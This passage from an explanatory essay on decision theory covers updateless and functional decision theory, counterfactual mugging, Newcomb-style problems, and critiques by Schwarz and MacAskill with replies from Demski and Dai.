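- **Omega considers every demonstration the agent might have seen.** The chance of the prize after tails equals the total probability that the agent would pay. If a particular demonstration has probability q, paying after it gains 1/2 × 100q = 50q and costs at most 10q. The agent should pay whatever the demonstration shows.

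An agent using UDT1.1 handles both cases correctly, learning from the demonstration when Omega's prediction takes it into account and ignoring it otherwise. Demski and colleagues want an agent to treat the results of its own thinking in the same way, so that it can abandon a terrible prior whenever it has no strategic reason to keep it.

It is not obvious what counts as an observation when an agent is only thinking. One proposal is to use its entire set of beliefs, so that a policy gives an action for each set of beliefs the agent might have. But a sentence that lists all of a logical inductor's current probabilities is longer than any sentence it has yet assigned a probability to. Sam Eisenstat's unpublished Bayesian logical induction deals with this by adding rules for very long sentences. Conditional on tomorrow's price for a sentence being 70 cents, the agent must give that sentence a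 probability of 70%. Today's price must also equal the average of the prices it expects tomorrow.

An agent could satisfy these rules by being certain that its prices will never change, which is clearly wrong while it is still learning. Earlier, in 2023, Soto and Demski also added conditions to logical induction and produced a version of UDT, though not a very good one. Demski and colleagues conjecture that two more conditions would help. The first is that the expected value of a sum should equal the sum of the expected values. The second is that an agent that believes a general law should believe its instances to the same degree, even when the sentences are very long.

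## Is it rational to keep to the plan after learning more?

When an agent in counterfactual mugging pays Omega $100, it already knows that it lost the coin toss. Both sides agree that agents who pay do better on average across both outcomes of the toss, and that this payment gets the agent nothing. They disagree about whether having a good plan gives an agent a reason to carry out a step that no longer helps.

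### Why pay?

UDT's formula clearly favours paying, but it is hard to imagine the agent's reasoning as it hands over the money. One extreme answer is that the agent regards every possible world as equally real. It believes it is acting after heads and after tails at once, and the prize after tails matters as much as the $100. Few people think about coin tosses this way, so an argument for paying has to persuade someone who believes that only heads happened.

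Yudkowsky and Soares similarly argue that in the version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes, the agent should leave the $1,000 behind even though it can see the million. CDT and EDT agents would both bind themselves to do this if they had advance notice, but binding oneself takes foresight and may cost money. They argue that if it is rational to bind oneself to an act, it is also rational to behave as though one were already bound.

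Defenders of keeping to the plan also appeal to the value of information. Economists generally hold that a rational agent should never expect to be worse off for learning something. In Newcomb's problem, an EDT agent takes one box when it can't see the contents and both boxes when it can, so it would pay not to see them.

The defenders of keeping to the plan say that both arguments depend on a simpler one, which is that agents who keep to it get more of what they want. They argue that anyone would be glad to hear that a beloved daughter followed a theory that recommends this, so it would be strange if a different theory were correct. They also expect a correct theory to endorse its own use, whereas causal decision theory advises its followers to stop using it in future dilemmas. Some causal decision theorists, including Simon Burgess and James Joyce, accept that rational agents can be inconsistent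 over time.

### Why refuse?

The case for refusing starts from what an agent controls. In *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory* (2021), the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz discusses a puzzle by Arif Ahmed, a defender of EDT. In this version of Newcomb's problem, the transparent box is empty, and the opaque box holds $100 if Omega predicted one-boxing. After choosing, but before seeing inside the opaque box, the agent must bet on whether Omega predicted correctly. A bet that Omega was right wins $25 or loses $75, and a bet that it was wrong wins $75 or loses $25.

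| Plan | Omega predicted one-boxing | Omega predicted two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| One box, bet that Omega was right | $125 | −$75 |
| One box, bet that Omega was wrong | $75 | $75 |
| Both boxes, bet that Omega was right | $25 | $25 |
| Both boxes, bet that Omega was wrong | $175 | −$25 |

Omega is almost always right, so when it is time to bet, the agent should bet that Omega's prediction was correct. But if the agent compares whole plans and holds the prediction fixed, as CDT requires, both plans that include this bet look bad, because the first pays less than the fourth in either column and the third pays less than the second. So CDT rejects the bet as part of a plan but recommends it later, even though the agent's preferences haven't changed and it has learned nothing important in between.

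Ahmed counts this against the principle behind two-boxing. Schwarz replies that an agent controls only its present choice and should treat its future acts like those of another person. Someone who has taken one box may notice that a different combination of choices would have paid more, but can no longer choose it. Evaluating a plan assumes control over several choices at once, which the agent never has.

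A UDT agent has no trouble with this puzzle because it does not hold the prediction fixed. It values the plans at about $125, $75, $25 and −$25, and is willing to carry out both steps of the first. Schwarz's point about control is a stronger objection in counterfactual mugging. A UDT agent can reply that it controls the output of a computation on which Omega's forecast also depends. This is a good reply in Newcomb's problem, where the forecast actually determined whether a box was filled. In counterfactual mugging, though, the forecast only affects what would have happened after tails, and a person can accept everything UDT assumes about computation and still not care what would have happened.

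### Earlier defences of keeping to a plan

Philosophers debated this question well before UDT. Edward McClennen defended "resolute choice" in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). A sophisticated chooser works out which plans it would later abandon and picks the best of the rest. A resolute chooser picks the best plan overall and then follows it. In Parfit's hitchhiker, the sophisticated chooser foresees that it wouldn't pay after being rescued, so it stays in the desert, while the resolute chooser promises to pay and does. McClennen argues that resolute choosers do better by their own standards and don't have to spend resources on binding themselves in advance.

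UDT reaches the same conclusion by the same argument, but a resolute chooser keeps to a plan it has actually adopted. In Nesov's version of counterfactual mugging, the agent first hears of the deal after the coin toss, so it has no plan to keep. Under UDT, it should still follow the plan that would have looked best before the toss.

David Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement* (1986) defends "constrained maximisation". A constrained maximiser passes up a gain to do its part in a joint strategy, roughly the one rational bargainers would agree on, provided it expects the others to do the same. People can often tell what others are disposed to do, so constrained maximisers get chances to cooperate that pure maximisers miss. UDT agents cooperate for a similar reason when they can predict one another, although UDT has no theory of bargaining to set the terms.

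Gauthier later narrowed this view in "Assure and Threaten" (1994), holding that one should carry out a plan only if doing so leaves one better off than never having adopted it. The hitchhiker's plan passes this test, since paying in town is better than staying in the desert. Alice's plan to retaliate fails once her threat has not stopped Bob from stealing, because retaliating would leave her worse off than if she had never made the threat. Paying Omega after heads also fails, since without the plan the person would still have the $100. UDT still recommends paying Omega, and it recommends that Alice retaliate if that was the best policy beforehand.

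Christopher Meacham's cohesive decision theory (2010) comes closest to UDT. Under this theory, people should act as they would have committed themselves to act, whether or not they ever had the opportunity, so it covers counterfactual mugging. The theory still needs an account of what would follow from each possible commitment. If only causal effects count, an agent has no reason to commit to cooperating with a distant copy, whereas UDT treats the copy's choice as following from the agent's own.

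### Functional decision theory

*Functional Decision Theory* presents these ideas to philosophers as a single rule that competes with CDT and EDT. The rule looks much like CDT's. Let V be the utility the agent gets, x its observation, P its probabilities and G a graph showing what depends on what. The operator "do" sets a variable to a chosen value and follows the arrows forward. A CDT agent picks the act a that maximises

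E(V | do(Act = a), Observation = x)

A functional decision theory (FDT) agent picks the a that maximises

E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

The CDT agent sets a variable for its physical act, while the FDT agent sets one for the output of its decision function. The CDT agent also updates on its observation x, whereas the FDT agent uses x only to find the right variable to set. FDT takes both features from UDT.

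UDT1 relies on a mathematical intuition to find logical consequences, while FDT requires a graph, as TDT did. The graph has to include what Yudkowsky and Soares call subjunctive dependence, the link between systems that compute the same function, like the calculators on Mars and Venus. Two calculators that happen to be pink are not linked in this way, since repainting one would not change the other's color. Yudkowsky and Soares say that the lack of a general method for discovering such a graph is perhaps the theory's largest open problem.

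Suppose an FDT agent sees two full transparent boxes. Omega is right 99% of the time, and the agent would take both boxes if it saw the large one empty. The agent compares two outputs for the input "full":

- Leave the $1,000: 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 990,010
- Take both: 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000

The agent leaves the $1,000. Although it can see the million, its calculation for taking both boxes mostly concerns a world in which the large box is empty. Yudkowsky and Soares deny that this is a delusion about changing the past. They argue that a CDT agent in a deterministic universe can also really take only one act, and that it too chooses by imagining others.

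One philosophy journal rejected the paper, though Schwarz, who refereed it, had recommended resubmission after major revisions. *The Journal of Philosophy* published another case for FDT, Levinstein and Soares's *Cheating Death in Damascus*, in 2020. The title comes from a story in which Death, a perfect predictor, tells someone in Damascus that it will come for them tomorrow. They can stay or flee to Aleppo, which costs $1,000, but Death will be in whichever city they choose.

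In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, survival is worth $1,000,000. An FDT agent stays and saves the $1,000 it would cost to flee. A CDT agent prefers whichever option it expects not to take. Joyce's version of CDT settles on staying with probability 50.05%. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that such an agent would not pay even $1 for a truly random coin that gave it a real chance of escape, because it already calculates as if Death's location were independent of its choice.

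Schwarz doubts that these cases would persuade causal decision theorists, most of whom do not think CDT gets them wrong. The disagreement has lasted, and *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026) reports that philosophers otherwise sympathetic to the LessWrong community still complain about its philosophical errors, especially in decision theory.

### Schwarz on good agents and good acts

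Schwarz (2018), in *On Functional Decision Theory*, imagines a blackmailer who demands $1 to keep a ruinous secret. The blackmailer is very good at predicting people, and the victim will never be in a similar situation again. Schwarz thinks the victim should obviously pay. FDT recommends refusing, because people who refuse are unlikely to receive such threats, but this victim has already received one. (As with the virus that crashes the market, this assumes that people who would refuse receive the threat rarely enough.)

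Schwarz admits that calling the recommendation insane is not much of an argument, since neither side can prove its verdict from neutral premises. He argues that the seemingly more neutral claim that FDT agents do better depends on how one measures success. Among people who have received the threat, those who follow CDT lose $1 and those who follow FDT are ruined. Over a lifetime, selfish FDT agents may do better because they face fewer threats. Schwarz thinks this is relevant to an engineer deciding what kind of agent to build, but it does not convince him that each of the agent's acts is rational.

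A commenter replied that with a perfect predictor, the situations in which CDT does better are impossible. Schwarz answered that his predictors are fallible, so these situations do occur, though rarely. Further facts about blackmail could not settle the disagreement, which is about how to compare decision theories. Schwarz would compare them across many decision problems regardless of how the agent came to face them, whereas defenders of FDT weight each problem by how likely the agent is to face it.

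Another defender suggested that people who receive the threat can't be sure they are real. They may exist only as a hypothetical case in the blackmailer's reasoning, and refusing would make this very likely. Schwarz replied that he is certain he is real and that nothing he could do would make him hypothetical.

Under FDT, an agent considers not only their own dispositions but also what would happen if FDT in general recommended an act. In Schwarz's example, someone knows that having children would make them miserable, but believes that their father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, this person might never have existed. They would rather exist miserably than not at all, so FDT recommends having children.

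Suppose a happy life is worth 10, a miserable one 4 and never existing 0. If m is the chance that the agent would not have existed had FDT recommended against children, having children is worth 4 and not having them is worth 10 × (1 − m). FDT therefore recommends children when m is above 60%. In that case, every FDT agent who faces this choice has a worse life than a CDT agent would. FDT does better only if the comparison includes people who were never born.

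Schwarz prefers to change what agents care about. A CDT agent with enough pride refuses blackmail because it would rather be ruined than give in. Someone who cares about their twin's prison sentence as much as their own has reason to stay silent in a Prisoner's Dilemma. In his example, each serves one year if both stay silent and five if both confess. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other serves ten. Staying silent therefore reduces the combined sentence from ten years to two if the twin is silent, and makes no difference to it if the twin confesses. These motives may be a good explanation of why people resist threats and cooperate. They don't give an agent reason to pay in counterfactual mugging, where paying helps nobody, unless the agent also values acting as its earlier self would have wanted.

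### MacAskill's bomb

William MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019) proposes a principle called Guaranteed Payoffs. Under this principle, if you are certain what state the world is in and what each act will bring, you should take the act with the best result. The paper then describes a case in which functional decision theory violates the principle.

You must take one of two open boxes, Left and Right. You can see a bomb in Left, and if you take that box you will burn slowly to death. Right is empty and costs $100 to take. Long ago, a predictor simulated you to find out which box you would take, and put a bomb in Left only if she predicted Right. She left a note saying that she predicted Right. She makes one mistake in a trillion trillion predictions. You are the last person in the universe, so your choice can't affect your reputation or anyone else.

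A policy of taking Right costs $100. A policy of taking Left loses you nothing unless the predictor makes a mistake, so it is the better policy in advance unless burning to death is worse than losing about $10^26. Under FDT, you should take Left and burn. MacAskill finds this much less plausible than the worst recommendations of CDT or EDT.

Demski answered that one should judge a choice by the probabilities that define the problem. Anyone who would take Left has only one chance in a trillion trillion of seeing the bomb. He compares complaining about that outcome to a gambler complaining that a very good bet lost. He also thinks a decision problem should specify how agents come to be in it. If you faced a bomb and a $100 fee with no predictor, UDT would recommend Right.

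Demski's reply shows that UDT has a clear standard of success, which MacAskill had found missing from the FDT paper. But the comparison with gambling is imperfect, because a gambler who has lost can't undo the bet, whereas the person facing the bomb can still take Right. *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025) emphasises that the agent and the predictor both depend on the agent's decision procedure. MacAskill can accept that and still deny that it matters to someone looking at the bomb.

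MacAskill, who had seen Demski's standard in a draft comment, tried to refute it with an example. Suppose you expect to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, then taste both and find that you prefer hummus. MacAskill argued that, judged by the prior, you should still choose avocado. Demski pointed out that this is a misunderstanding, because the best policy under the prior is to choose whichever sandwich you turn out to prefer.

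Dai thought that one version of the bomb argument works, at least for humans. If the simulation saw an empty Left box, your response to seeing a bomb had no effect on the prediction, so UDT also recommends Right. If the simulation saw a bomb, you can't tell whether you are the simulation or the real person. Someone who cares only about "me" would take Right in case they are real, since a simulation has nothing to lose. UDT can't represent this kind of selfish value.

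A commenter objected that even this person would have wanted to commit to Left before looking. Dai replied that the person could say they had made no such commitment. Dai did not know how to answer that without showing that selfish values are wrong.

MacAskill proposes using CDT to evaluate characters and rules as well as acts. A utilitarian can hold that the right act is the one with the best results, yet recommend becoming someone who almost never lies. Similarly, it may be best to be the kind of person who cooperates, even though defecting is the right act. On this view, Yudkowsky and Soares compare a good way of making decisions with two theories about which acts are right.

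Demski responds that separating these levels does not remove the conflict between them. He thinks the best decision procedures should follow the best policies, and the best policies should take the best actions. In many of these problems, an agent using CDT would choose to switch to FDT for future decisions, while an agent using FDT would choose to keep it. MacAskill can accept this mismatch because he doesn't require acts and characters to agree. His proposal helps less in Nesov's version of counterfactual mugging, because by the time the agent hears of the deal, having the character of someone who pays can only cost the agent money.

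### Which processes run the same function?

MacAskill also argues that FDT's recommendations are often unclear. Suppose Omega knows only that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both. This could be enough to create a Newcomb problem, even though Omega is not running anything like the agent's algorithm. If FDT treats the connection as only a correlation, it recommends taking both boxes here and in most other realistic versions of the problem.

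Demski was willing to accept this for some weak predictors. In other cases there may be a partial connection. Perhaps a tenth of Scots grew up with a fairy tale that influences how they choose in Newcomb's problem. If you are one of them and imagine having chosen differently, you might have to imagine that the others did too.

MacAskill also imagines gradually turning a simple physical cause, like the lesion that makes people want to smoke, into a predictor. At some point a tiny change would flip FDT's recommendation. Demski points out that any theory that maximises expected value has such tipping points, since a tiny change can make one option slightly better than another. Demski's reply answers the complaint about sharp changes but doesn't explain when a physical process begins to count as a predictor.

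MacAskill's most basic objection is that there may be no fact about which algorithm a physical system runs. He describes a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign whenever ours would not, and omits it whenever ours would show one. The two machines compute the same function if the foreign sign means the opposite of ours, but different functions if it means the same. Whether Omega ran your algorithm would then depend on how someone interpreted Omega's symbols.

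UDT can handle this example, because Dai's original proposal requires only that one program's output have logical consequences for the other, not that the two programs be the same. Either calculator's display determines the other's under both interpretations. MacAskill's other example is harder. Under a suitable interpretation, the states of the American economy might match the steps of the agent's reasoning, and the agent would then have to suppose that the economy changes with its decision. One could reject interpretations that nobody could use to predict anything, but this needs a precise rule. Demski agreed that a satisfactory account must rule out such matches. He thought other theories would eventually need such an account too, for example to explain which physical systems are conscious.

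### Commitment to one's past self

These arguments mostly compare agents whose decision theories are already settled. In *Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT*, Stastny (2023) asks what could persuade someone who does not follow UDT to start acting in accordance with it. Acting updatelessly means, roughly, doing something that is bad by one's current judgment, so the person needs a reason that does not assume UDT. Stastny considers several possibilities, including making a general commitment in advance and switching directly to UDT.

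A proposal from July 2026 develops the idea that people who expect to deal with good predictors have reason to commit now to doing whatever they will later wish they had committed to. Someone who makes this commitment will pay the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker and refuse blackmail. They can agree with MacAskill that each of these acts is irrational on its own, and still do it out of loyalty to their past self. The proposal doesn't make the bomb case easier to accept, since someone who has made the commitment still takes Left and burns.

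This separates the question of whether to make a commitment from the question of whether to keep it, which UDT usually combines. Causal decision theorists can agree that the commitment is worth making, because it changes what later predictors will expect. It is less clear why someone should keep it when the time comes. If the commitment has changed them so thoroughly that they can't break it, they have no choice to make. If they can break it, they face the original question again, unless they have come to care about loyalty for its own sake. In that case the proposal is close to Schwarz's suggestion of changing what agents value.

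The commitment also can't influence a prediction made before it. The proposal's author considers this unimportant for humans, since probably nobody has yet predicted them in enough detail. It would matter for an agent if a blackmailer had copied its code before it made the commitment. The author finds the commitment account useful for explaining UDT to sceptics but does not think it is ultimately correct, because a full justification would have to address questions about alternative realities and what it means to affect the past.

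### Dai's reassessment

By 2023, Dai was no longer confident that UDT was on the right track. In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, Dai suggested that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had been wrong to present FDT as a clear advance, and that philosophers might have taken more interest if the institute had presented this line of work as revealing new problems. Before UDT, the field had one major open problem, the dispute between CDT and EDT over Newcomb's problem. Dai listed seven more, including selfish values, the mixed population in which CDT agents do best, and logical counterfactuals.

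Another problem on the list is how humans, who can't read their own source code, should reason about their logical connections with other agents. As far as Dai knew, nobody had a definitive solution to any of the seven problems, and most were wide open. By then Dai had mostly left decision theory for metaphilosophy, the study of how philosophy makes progress.

In a comment on the post, Dai withdrew some of the criticism of the institute, having reviewed drafts of its papers without objecting to how they presented FDT. Early on, UDT looked like a clear advance because it seemed to solve Newcomb's problem, counterfactual mugging, cooperation between copies and anthropic reasoning all at once. Nobody knew then that the remaining problems would stay open for so long.

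Kosoy was more optimistic, arguing that the early formal versions may all be wrong but that later work on learning agents supports the intuition behind UDT and many of its recommendations. Dai was reluctant to become more confident on that basis. In Dai's experience, when a philosophical problem seems close to a final solution, new problems tend to appear and show that it is still far from solved.
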